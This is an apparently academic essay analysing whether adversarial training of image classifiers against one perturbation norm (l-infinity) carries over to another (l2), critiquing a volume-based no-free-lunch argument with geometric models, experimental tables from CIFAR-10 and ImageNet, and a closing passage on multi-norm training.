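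| Average number of harmful points in the ball | No defence | Radius 0.83, overlap 10⁻⁸¹ | Radius 0.50, overlap 16% | Radius 0.37, overlap 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 57% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.98% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.995% |

The no-free-lunch argument holds in this case. If an image has exactly one harmful point in the ball of radius 0.83, the defence removes it with probability about 10⁻⁸¹, which is the "null probability" that Araujo and colleagues had in mind. With two points, the chance of removing both is about 10⁻¹⁶². An attacker needs only one harmful point, so when there are many, the argument holds even in low dimensions. If there are a thousand, a defence that covers 99% of the ball still leaves about ten.

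Early work on adversarial examples suggested a somewhat similar picture. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by random sampling. Goodfellow and colleagues considered and rejected a more extreme version, in which adversarial examples are everywhere but only at precise locations, like the rational numbers among the reals. When they moved an image along the direction of a gradient attack, it stayed misclassified over long stretches, so the misclassified region was broad and continuous.

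Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, which is hard to explain if they are scattered at random and independently for each network. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations made for one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with different layer sizes. Gaussian noise about one and a half times as large caused no errors in the second network. Under independence, a perturbation made for one network should fool the other about as rarely as noise does.

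Gradient attacks would also have difficulty finding isolated points, because the loss elsewhere doesn't indicate where they are. In practice, one gradient step is often enough to find an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that for a class of convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the answer with at least 95% probability. Some isolated harmful points may still exist, but known attacks do not depend on them. This is a problem for the no-free-lunch argument, which works best under the scatter model.

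### A boundary with a random direction

If harmful regions are broad, a simple model for them is a half-space, in which everything on the far side of a flat boundary is harmful. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each colour value, and its answer depends on whether the score is positive. Every direction of w is equally likely.

Suppose no perturbation in a cube of radius e changes the answer. The most damaging perturbation in the cube moves every colour value by e, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, and changes the score by e times ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm of w. The score must therefore be at least that far from zero. An l2 attacker does best by moving straight along w, which changes the score by ‖w‖₂, the l2 norm of w, for each unit of distance. The l2 distance to the boundary is therefore at least

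e × ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

With two weights, 3 and 4, the ratio is 7/5, so an l-infinity margin of 0.031 guarantees an l2 margin of 0.043. The ratio can be much larger in high dimensions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* that for a random direction the ratio approaches √(2/π) × √d, or about 0.80√d. For CIFAR-10 this is 44.2, so an l-infinity margin of 0.031 gives an l2 margin of 1.37. This exceeds the l2 attacker's budget of 0.83, so every l2 attack within the budget fails.

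Volume gives such a different impression because of the cube's corners. They hardly affect the overlap, but a perfect defence has to hold there too. A flat boundary facing a typical direction would cut off a corner even if it were much farther than 0.83 from the image.

The guarantee is much weaker when w has only a few large entries. In the extreme case, where the classifier uses a single colour value, an l-infinity margin of 0.031 gives an l2 margin of 0.031, because the l2 attacker can apply the whole perturbation to that value. The next table converts the margins in both directions for different weights.

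| Weights | ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ | l2 margin implied by an l-infinity margin of 0.031 | l-infinity margin implied by an l2 margin of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 3,072 of equal size | 55.4 | 1.72 | 0.015 |
| random direction | 44.2 | 1.37 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 of equal size, rest zero | 31.6 | 0.98 | 0.026 |
| 717 of equal size, rest zero | 26.8 | 0.83 | 0.031 |
| 100 of equal size, rest zero | 10 | 0.31 | 0.083 |
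| one, rest zero | 1 | 0.031 | 0.83 |

The l-infinity defence is enough whenever the ratio is at least 0.83/0.031, or about 26.8. For random directions, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so 26.8 is more than 80 standard deviations below the average. A standard concentration inequality for the sphere puts the chance of a ratio that low under 10⁻⁶⁰, so in this model the l-infinity defence has practically no chance of failing.

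An l2 defence protects less well against l-infinity attacks than an l-infinity defence does against l2 attacks. In a random direction, an l2 margin of 0.83 guarantees an l-infinity margin of only 0.019, so an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.031 may get through. Araujo and colleagues call their reasoning "perfectly general" and say that it works equally well in reverse. That is true of the overlap between the two balls, but with a flat boundary one defence can protect against the other attack better than the reverse. A flat boundary that clears the ball extending further along w also clears the other ball. So for every flat boundary, at least one of the two perfect defences protects fully against the other kind of attack.

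Adversarial examples still exist in this model, because without a defence both attackers can typically reach the boundary within their budgets. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* notes that for a random w, changing the sign of w·x takes an l2 change of order ‖x‖/√d. The quantity ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square colour value of the image, about 0.5 for an ordinary photograph. Dividing it by 44.2 gives an l-infinity distance of about 0.011.

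A real network's boundary is curved, but Franceschi and colleagues show that similar formulas for random noise hold if the boundary is nearly flat around its closest point to the image, with the gradient at that point replacing w. They also tested an estimate based on random directions. For several norms, it closely predicted the noise level at which 1.5% of random perturbations fooled VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. This is indirect evidence that the gradients of ordinary networks are spread over many pixels.

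An l-infinity defence may change that. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a simple linear classifier, training on the worst perturbation in a cube of radius ε amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the score in favour of the correct answer, so the classifier benefits from a smaller ‖w‖₁. They compare this to an L1 penalty, a standard way of pushing weights towards zero. The weights in their MNIST networks were noticeably more localised after adversarial training. If the defence concentrates the weights on fewer pixels, it also lowers the ratio that converts l-infinity protection into l2 protection. If a CIFAR-10 classifier weighted some colour values equally and ignored the rest, the guarantee would be lost once it used fewer than 717 of the 3,072 values.

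Curvature is a separate problem, because a certificate for the cube does not prevent the decision boundary from bending towards the image just outside a face, where an l2 attacker could reach it. Certificates for piecewise-linear networks have to account for this bending explicitly.

### Wolpert's theorems

The argument is named after a set of results by the computer scientist David Wolpert, which the 2020 version of the paper by Araujo and colleagues does not cite. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarises them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely, and that the same is true of search algorithms.

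*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the previous days, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one. Its average error rate is therefore one half, even if it always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

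The standard objection is that real problems are not uniformly distributed. If all sequences are equally likely, the past gives no information about what comes next, so averaging uniformly already assumes that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the uniformity assumption by compression. Almost no uniformly random set of labels can be compressed by much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible sets of labels. They used trained convolutional networks to compress the CIFAR-10 labels substantially, which practically rules out a uniform draw as their source.

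Wolpert agrees that the real distribution isn't uniform and says that the theorems are not a reason to assume it is. But he argues that non-uniformity alone doesn't justify any particular algorithm. In his formula, performance is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each problem, so it depends on how well the two lists match. A non-uniform distribution might just as well favour the opposite of a given algorithm as the algorithm itself.

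*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that experience alone cannot settle this either. It applies the counting argument to sequences of problems. If every sequence of future problems is equally possible, the problems solved so far give no information about the next one. Learning therefore has to start from some bias that did not come from the data.

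Wolpert asked users of an algorithm to show that the true distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he should first justify the uniform distribution, and they point out that philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating it as the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. They accept the weaker result that every algorithm working from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This result does not require the uniform distribution.

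The argument about defences has a similar weaker version, which is that some classifier with a perfect l-infinity defence fails against l2 attacks, such as the one that uses a single colour value. This requires only that the l2 ball sticks out of the cube, not a uniform distribution or many dimensions. But it shows only that such a classifier exists, whereas the original claim was that protection is extremely unlikely.

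The half-space model also shows that assuming uniformity is not neutral, because the result depends on what is spread evenly. The l-infinity defence is useless against l2 attacks if harmful points are spread evenly, but almost certain to work if boundary directions are. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier could justify either assumption. The random-direction model is closer to Wolpert's approach because it averages over classifiers, whereas the scatter model averages over the perturbations of one image.

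### Is there a favourable bias?

Araujo and colleagues respond to the complaint about uniformity by saying that the distribution behind existing defences, whatever it is, has "no favorable bias" that would help a defender escape their theorem. As in Wolpert's reply, a critic has to show that the distribution departs from uniformity in a way that helps the defender.

That demand is fair, because harmful perturbations could be distributed even less favourably than uniformly, for example if they all lay outside the cube. But the harmful perturbations of a trained network can be measured, unlike Wolpert's distribution over all future problems. One can attack an l-infinity-trained network with l2 perturbations and count how often the attack fails, so there is no need to argue about the burden of proof.

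Araujo and colleagues support their reply mostly with evidence about where successful perturbations lie, which does not measure how many images are still vulnerable. They compare l2 attacks on networks with and without l-infinity adversarial training, and find that after training the successful perturbations lie further outside the cube. This is to be expected if the defence works at all. A perfect l-infinity defence leaves no successful perturbations inside the cube, so any that remain must be outside it, whether there are many or hardly any.

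Their Carlini-Wagner attack provides better evidence. After l-infinity training, most of the perturbations the attack found had moved out of the cube but were still within the l2 limit. Araujo and colleagues conclude that the l2 robustness of the trained network is "almost null". However, that experiment used an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and varied the l2 radius, so it does not establish the same result for an l-infinity radius of 0.031 and an l2 radius of 0.83.

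The paper's own accuracy figures at those radii are hard to reconcile with "no favorable bias". Under the l2 version of PGD, the network classified 0% of images correctly with no defence and 37% with l-infinity adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 43% under the l-infinity attack it had trained against. The scatter model predicts almost no improvement in l2 accuracy from even a perfect l-infinity defence, and this one was far from perfect. A stronger l2 attack might well lower the 37%, but unless accuracy fell almost to zero, the harmful perturbations in this network are distributed more favourably for the defender than they would be in a uniform scatter.

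## Where real attacks land, compared with a uniform draw

Araujo and colleagues recorded where PGD attacks put their perturbations on CIFAR-10, and we can easily calculate where uniform draws from the same balls would fall. They attacked Wide-ResNets, a common type of image network. One had no defence, and the other was adversarially trained against the norm that the attack did not limit. They measured each perturbation in that norm.

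| Average | Uniform draw (calculated) | PGD, no defence | PGD, after training against the other norm | Limit of the other ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 norm of l-infinity perturbations | 0.99 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 0.83 |
| l-infinity norm of l2 perturbations | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.031 |

In every case, PGD lands further outside the other ball than a uniform draw does. On an undefended network, the l-infinity perturbations are more extreme than the l2 ones. Their length of 1.40 is about 50 standard deviations above the average for a uniform draw from the cube, because the standard deviation is only 0.008. It is most of the way to the corners, which are at 1.72. The l2 perturbations look more ordinary, since about one uniform draw in 600 has a coordinate as large as their 0.075. After l-infinity training, they have a coordinate of 0.200, which a uniform draw reaches with a probability of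 only about 10⁻³⁸.

So the uniform assumption describes PGD poorly. But the volume argument depends only on whether a perturbation falls inside the other ball, and this practically never happens with either PGD or a uniform draw. Araujo and colleagues stress that none of their l2 perturbations lay inside the cube, but uniform draws would have given the same result, so we can't use this finding to tell whether the assumption holds.

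The preprint's table wrongly lists all the l-infinity perturbations as lying inside the l2 ball, which is impossible if their average l2 norm is 1.40. The accompanying text places them all outside the ball, and the December 2020 version keeps the norms but drops the faulty rows.

### How PGD produces these numbers

In its l-infinity form, PGD moves every colour value by the same amount at each step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, however large or small that gradient is. A value that keeps moving the same way soon reaches the limit of 0.031 and stays there, while a value whose gradient keeps changing sign stays somewhere between the limits. An average norm of 1.40 would result if about half the values were at the limit and the rest were spread evenly. For 1.64, the share at the limit would be about 87%.

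This pushes perturbations towards the corners, which is the right direction for attacking a simple classifier. Franceschi and colleagues prove that if the decision boundary is flat, a growing cube around the image first touches it at a corner.

Adversarial training probably makes the corners easier to reach. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) that adversarially trained networks have flatter boundaries near the image. On a flatter surface, the gradient changes less between steps, so more pixel values would keep moving in the same direction until they reached the perturbation limit.

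In its l2 form, PGD moves along the gradient itself, so colour values with a larger gradient change more. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the largest change would average about 0.056, as in a uniform draw. The measured 0.075 suggests that the gradient is only slightly uneven. When the largest change is 0.200, that single colour value accounts for about 6% of the perturbation's squared length, compared with 0.03% if all 3,072 values contributed equally.

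That fits the earlier point that l-infinity training rewards a classifier for concentrating its weights, but it does not show that the weights are concentrated enough to matter. For a flat boundary, a perfect l-infinity defence also stops the l2 attacker if the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is at least 26.8. Suppose the perturbation is parallel to w and its largest entry is 0.200 out of a length of 0.83. The ratio could then be anything from about 4 to 54, depending on how evenly the rest is spread over the other 3,071 entries, so the largest entry alone is not enough to tell whether the ratio reaches 26.8.

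### What the norms leave out

PGD uses its whole budget, and nearly all uniform draws from a high-dimensional l2 ball use almost all of it too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that nearly all of such a ball's volume lies just under its surface. In a ball of radius ε in d dimensions, only about 1/d of the volume is deeper than ε × ln(d)/d. For CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.83, that depth is about 0.002, and about 99.97% of uniform draws land within it.

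The same is true of the cube if one looks only at the largest coordinate, because at least one of 3,072 uniform values is almost certain to come very close to the limit. PGD, however, brings a large share of the coordinates to the limit at once, so the l2 norm is a more informative measurement for the cube.

The averages also include every perturbation, whether or not it fooled the network. This hardly matters for the undefended network, because PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. But the two adversarially trained networks each still labelled 37% of the attacked images correctly, so the figures of 1.64 and 0.200 include failed attacks and might be different for successful attacks alone.

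A more basic problem is that PGD returns only one perturbation per run, and its position depends on both the network and the search procedure. Even if half the perturbations in the ball fooled the network, l2 PGD would still end near the surface and l-infinity PGD would still move towards a corner. Learning about the adversarial region (all the perturbations that fool the network) requires attacks with a different objective, or many attacks on the same image.

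### The Carlini-Wagner shift

The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the shortest perturbation that works. Araujo and colleagues ran it for 60 iterations. On the undefended network, 70% of the adversarial examples it found lay inside both the l-infinity ball (a cube) and the l2 ball, and 30% lay outside the cube but inside the l2 ball. After l-infinity adversarial training, those shares were 29% and 71%.

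If adversarial examples were spread uniformly, about one in 10⁸¹ would lie inside both balls, but 70% of those the attack found were there. This particular departure from uniformity helps the defender, since an l-infinity defence covers those examples.

The reason is that short perturbations fit inside the cube. When l2 PGD attacks the undefended network, the largest change to any colour value is 9% of the perturbation's total length. At that ratio, any perturbation shorter than about 0.34 fits inside the cube, and undefended networks usually have a boundary closer than that. After l-infinity training, PGD's largest change was 24% of the total length, and at that ratio a perturbation has to be shorter than about 0.13 to fit. So the shift could come from longer perturbations, more uneven ones, or both, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

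The remaining 29% show that adversarial training had only partly cleared the cube of adversarial examples. The 70% may also be too low, because the attack ran for only 60 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner ran it for thousands, and a search that stops early tends to return perturbations that are longer than necessary.

Before training, the attack could land inside the cube even if most of the adversarial region was outside it, because the attack finds the region's nearest point. If the boundary is flat, at a distance of 0.1 and with a typical direction, its nearest point is well inside the cube. The adversarial region extends from there to the edge of the l2 ball, and almost all of its volume is near that edge, outside the cube. A defence that removes the adversarial examples inside the cube has to push the boundary back, which may also remove the outer part of the region, depending on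 the boundary's shape.

### Evidence for a wide spread

A 2017 experiment by Mądry and colleagues gives some evidence about that shape. They restarted PGD many times on the same image and compared the points where it stopped, which are approximate local maxima of the loss. These points were about as far apart as random points in the l-infinity ball, and the angles between them, measured from the original image, were close to 90°.

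Two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube of radius 0.031 are about 1.40 apart on average. Two perpendicular perturbations that far apart would each be about 0.99 long. That is the length of a uniform draw, but it is well below the 1.40 that Araujo and colleagues measured. Differences between the networks or the step sizes may explain the mismatch.

These results rule out a single tight cluster containing all the maxima. They are weaker evidence that the maxima lie in separate, scattered regions, because near-right angles are common in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a flat boundary at 0.1, two random points from the slice of the l2 ball beyond the boundary belong to the same region, yet the angle between them is typically about 89°.

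Mądry and colleagues found that the loss along the straight line between two maxima dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image. A single flat boundary could not produce those perturbations, so the harmful region must bend or have several parts.

Another approach is to count independent directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) looks for as many mutually orthogonal adversarial perturbations as possible. The method treats the loss as linear near the image, so a perturbation succeeds if its component along the gradient is large enough. If each perturbation's alignment is the cosine of its angle with the gradient, the squares of the alignments add up to at most 1. This means k perturbations can each have an alignment of 1/√k, but each must then be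 √k times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation.

With a shortest perturbation of 0.1 and a budget of 0.83, this allows up to 68 directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts the construction to l-infinity attacks, using perturbations at the corners of the cube and the signs of the gradient. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the original experiments found many such directions, and that a large share of them also fooled a second network.

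However, the count can be large even when the adversarial region fills very little of the ball. The figure of 68 comes from a single flat boundary, and the region behind it takes up about 10⁻¹¹ of the ball. Mądry and colleagues also thought that a single flat boundary didn't explain all the variety in adversarial perturbations, because they had found some that pointed against the gradient.

In 2026, Paiton and colleagues made a more direct measurement, without treating the loss as linear. They took 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, that both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50. The next table, calculated from the accuracies in their appendix, gives the share of images whose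 boundary was within a given l2 distance.

| l2 distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

On the ordinary network, even the tenth direction led to an error within 0.5 for every image. Perturbations in the fiftieth direction were still hard to see. The researchers also tried 100 random directions within the space spanned by these perturbations, and in most cases the boundary was not much further away than in the original directions. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary.

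Flat boundaries also can't explain all 50 directions. With only one flat boundary, the first perturbation would go straight towards it, and no perturbation at right angles to the first would reach it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so nine flat boundaries could supply at most nine directions, provided that the search finds the shortest perturbation each time. The rest must come from curvature. This matters for the half-space model, in which an l-infinity defence almost always protects against l2 attacks, because that result assumes a flat boundary.

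Still, 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, and the search picked them because they were bad for the network. The results show a substantial region of errors close to the image, but they don't show that errors are common in the ball.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report much higher dimensions for a different set, which contains every input that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, however far the input is from any photograph. To sample this set, they started from images of pure noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence was high enough. They then computed an effective dimension, which is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction.

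The class regions of an undefended Wide-ResNet had an effective dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. Salvatore and colleagues infer that almost any image must be close to the region of every wrong class. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional class regions correlated with higher accuracy under attack, as they had predicted.

I don't read 3,060 as evidence for the uniform assumption. The samples start as noise that varies equally in every direction, and if the gradient steps move them only a little, they keep most of that variation. Dimension also measures how many directions a region extends in, not how much of the perturbation set it fills. A half-space has full dimension, and so does the tiny slice of a ball beyond a boundary.

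### Evidence for concentration

The evidence suggests that adversarial regions are small by volume. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) wanted to measure the size of the region around each image. They rejected the obvious method, drawing random perturbations from the l2 ball and counting how many fool the network, because the region is far too small for random draws to hit.

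Saving an image with fewer brightness levels is an everyday version of this experiment. It shifts each colour value by a small rounding error, and engineers often model these errors as a uniform draw from a cube. Franceschi and colleagues tested this on the 2014 network VGG-19 with 8,000 images. Most could be cut to 3 bits per colour value without changing the network's label. That leaves eight levels, so rounding moves a value by up to about 16 of the usual 255 steps, twice the l-infinity radius in the running example. The researchers also used dithering, which makes coarse images look better, so the errors were not exactly uniform. Even so, a network can tolerate rounding errors much larger than the adversarial perturbations that easily fool it.

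Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, looked at what happens between these two extremes. They picked a random subspace with m of the d dimensions and searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation inside it. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an ordinary attack. For boundaries that are flat or only slightly curved, they proved that the length is roughly

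√(d/m) × (length of the shortest adversarial perturbation)

The formula again comes from the gradient. A random subspace captures about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, so the attacker has to move about √(d/m) times as far. The captured share varies little when d is large. For a random subspace with a quarter of CIFAR-10's dimensions, the typical share is 50%, and a bound in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) puts it at 44% or more with a probability above 99%.

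Fawzi and colleagues checked the rule on four undefended networks of the time, using 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured lengths were 0% to 10% above the prediction. The largest gap was for a small CIFAR-10 network and subspaces with about 31 dimensions, a hundredth of the input's. The shortest perturbation within these subspaces was 11 times as long as the shortest one overall, compared with the predicted 10 times.

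With a boundary at 0.1 and an l2 budget of 0.83, an attacker confined to about 50 random dimensions out of 3,072 could usually still succeed, while one confined to a single random direction would almost always fail. This counts against harmful perturbations being isolated points, since a random subspace would then almost certainly miss all of them, and against their filling the ball at all densely, since random noise would then find them.

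Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries curve much more along adversarial directions than along random ones. The curvature they measured can therefore be consistent with the good fit to a rule for nearly flat boundaries, since a boundary can be nearly flat in random directions and still curve in the directions an attacker searches.

Olivier and Raj measure how far an attacker has to turn from a random direction to find a perturbation that works. They run PGD inside cones of different widths around the direction and average the smallest successful angle, usually over 100 directions. For the flat boundary at 0.1, only about one random perturbation in a hundred billion is harmful, but turning a typical one by about 7° would make it harmful.

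Olivier and Raj acknowledge that the angle depends on the region's shape as well as its size. Their example is a network that fails whenever the bottom-left pixel gets brighter. Half of all perturbations would be harmful, but from many starting directions the nearest harmful one would still be some distance away. The angle translates directly into a number of harmful perturbations only when they are spread evenly.

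The shape of adversarial regions also affects which defences work. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) compare regions of equal volume but different shape. In their theory, random noise protects well against thin filaments, because a small push moves the image out of them, and badly against one large ball. They don't measure which shape is closer to the adversarial regions of real networks.

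Some authors expect a kind of uniformity, but over a cap-shaped region rather than the whole ball. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, discuss an artificial dataset whose two classes are concentric spheres, where a classifier's errors form a cap on the sphere. They argue from symmetry that typical l2 attacks on many different inputs would land roughly evenly over that cap. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also assumes a cap-shaped region, but around a single image. Neither claim was measured on photographs, and the curvature results suggest that real regions are less regular. Even if attacks did land evenly over such a cap, the overlap of 10⁻⁸¹ would not apply, because it describes points spread over the whole ball.

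A defence can also shrink the region of harmful perturbations without making attacks less successful. Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. An attacker who can find the remaining 1% still succeeds every time, so the network's accuracy under attack stays at zero. Conversely, in their tests on CIFAR-10 networks, many gains on robustness benchmarks came from removing the last few harmful perturbations around images that were already almost safe.

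## How much protection against one norm reaches another

Accuracy under attack directly tests the volume argument's prediction of "null" protection. Araujo and colleagues trained copies of a Wide-ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 in different ways and attacked each copy with 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity PGD, radius 0.031 | l2 PGD, radius 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 94% | 0% | 0% |
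| l-infinity adversarial training | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| l2 adversarial training | 85% | 37% | 52% |

Training against one norm gave substantial but incomplete protection against the other, raising accuracy from 0% to 37% in both directions. Under l2 attack, l-infinity training reached about 71% of the accuracy of l2 training, and under l-infinity attack, l2 training reached about 86% of the accuracy of l-infinity training. Araujo and colleagues stress the gap, noting that l2 training did 40% better than l-infinity training under l2 attack, and call each defence "inadequate" against the other norm.

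The result is much closer to the flat-boundary model's prediction than to the scatter model's. For a boundary in a typical direction, the flat-boundary model predicts that the 43% of images that withstood the l-infinity attack would also withstand the l2 attack.

PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the 37% might be too high. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) tested the same architecture with two stronger versions of PGD, at radii of 8/255 (about 0.031) for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1.

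| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 82.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% |
| l2 | 88.2% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 36.1% |
| l1 | 83.7% | 30.7% | 65.1% | 61.6% |

A smaller undefended network got every image wrong under all three attacks, so the 59.7% is almost certainly a real gain. The 59.7% also provides a rough check on the earlier 37%, since a straight line from 82.6% with no attack through 59.7% at radius 0.5 reaches about 45% at radius 0.83. The true figure at 0.83 could be near zero only if accuracy dropped abruptly after 0.5.

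The fraction of the l2 ball that lies inside the cube drops abruptly, from about a fifth at radius 0.5 to 10⁻⁸¹ at radius 0.83. Between the two experiments, accuracy against l2 attacks fell from 59.7% to 37% for l-infinity-trained networks and from 70.9% to 52% for l2-trained networks. Both kinds of network lost roughly 20 points, as one would expect from a larger attack radius.

Results are similar on ImageNet, where images have 150,528 dimensions. Croce and Hein attacked published networks there with an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l2 radius of 2. By calculation, less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of that l2 ball lies inside the l-infinity cube. An l-infinity-trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got 17.7% right under l2 attack, compared with 41.5% after one more epoch (one pass through the training images) of l2 training. An l-infinity-trained vision transformer called XCiT-S got 45.3%,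 compared with 51.4% after the extra epoch. The overlap is the same for both networks, so it can't explain why much more protection carried over in the transformer.

### The claim that nothing carries over

Croce and Hein wrote in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) that l-infinity-trained models "are not more robust than normal ones" against small perturbations in other norms. In their 2022 paper, they instead credit such models with "non trivial robustness" to l2 attacks. They cite one of the same sources for this, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019).

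Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack, then tested them against 32 attacks of different kinds and sizes. L2 training did only slightly worse than l-infinity training against l-infinity attacks, and better against everything else. But training on strong elastic deformations, which bend the image, lowered accuracy against all the other kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of radii can mislead, by deliberately picking mismatched ranges that made l1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

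So the 2019 statement was too broad, but it is nearly right for l2 attacks on MNIST and for l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, where l-infinity training reaches only 9.1% accuracy. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh measured 8.5% accuracy under l2 attack for an undefended network and 11.3% for an l-infinity-trained one. Croce and Hein measured 8.4% under l2 attack for their own l-infinity-trained network, and 0% under l-infinity attack for an l2-trained one.

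L-infinity training protected against l2 perturbations better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, the opposite of what the overlap in volume predicts. The MNIST tests used an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and an l2 radius of 2, which puts about 98% of the l2 ball's volume inside the l-infinity cube. By volume, a perfect l-infinity defence would cover nearly every l2 perturbation, yet l-infinity training gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training gave 37% protection, even though the balls had equal volume and a perfect l-infinity defence would cover practically none of the l2 perturbations.

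Tramèr and Boneh found the reason in the first layer of the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, which had learned to subtract a threshold from each pixel value and replace anything negative with zero. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, with a value of 0, so an attacker who can raise them by at most 0.3 can't get most of them past the threshold. An l2 attacker can concentrate the budget on a few dozen pixels and raise them by more than 0.3. Those perturbations lie in the 2% of the ball outside the cube. This is a real example of the curvature that the flat-boundary model leaves out. This thresholding probably works less well on colour photographs, which have fewer pixels at exactly zero.

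The thresholds also make PGD an unreliable test. Below the threshold, a small change to a pixel has no effect on the output, so the gradient gives an l2 or l1 attacker no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network had high accuracy under PGD in those norms, but attacks that use only the predicted label broke it. Weak attacks can therefore lead us to overestimate how much protection carries over, which is why the stronger tests on CIFAR-10 matter.

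### Zero per cent under an unlimited attack

Araujo and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, and all three networks in their experiment scored 0%. They concluded that l-infinity training gives "no extra benefit in terms of robustness" against it. But the attack has no upper limit on the length of the perturbation. With a large enough perturbation, an attacker can fool practically any useful classifier, if necessary by changing a picture of a ship into a picture of a frog. A score of 0% shows only that the attack succeeded on every image at some distance, whether the perturbation had length 0.2 or 2.

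The l2-trained network also scored 0%, although it had withstood l2 PGD on 52% of the images. In their own tests, Tramèr and Boneh made the two attacks comparable by discarding Carlini-Wagner perturbations outside the ball.

According to the preprint's text, all the Carlini-Wagner perturbations lie inside the l2 ball, even after l-infinity training. If that ball had a radius of 0.83, the network's true l2 accuracy would be zero and PGD would have missed the adversarial examples. This is hard to reconcile with the 59.7% accuracy that Croce and Hein measured at radius 0.5 on the same architecture, because nearly all the images that withstood attack at 0.5 would need a decision boundary between 0.5 and 0.83 away. The preprint's table separates the perturbations only into those inside and outside the overlap, so the outside group may include some longer than 0.83. In the December 2020 version,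 Araujo and colleagues plotted perturbations beyond the l2 limit separately and dropped the 0% scores.

### Training against several norms

Even if a good deal of protection carries over, a network trained on one norm remains weaker against the others. The obvious remedy is to train on several norms at once, and there are three basic strategies:

- Random: pick one norm at random for each batch of images and attack only in that norm.
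- Average: run an attack in every norm and train on all the results.
- Maximum: run an attack in every norm and train only on the result with the highest loss for each image.

The random strategy takes about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, while the other two require running a full attack for every norm. The maximum strategy trains the model directly against an attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image. Researchers measure protection against such an attacker with union accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under every attack in the test.

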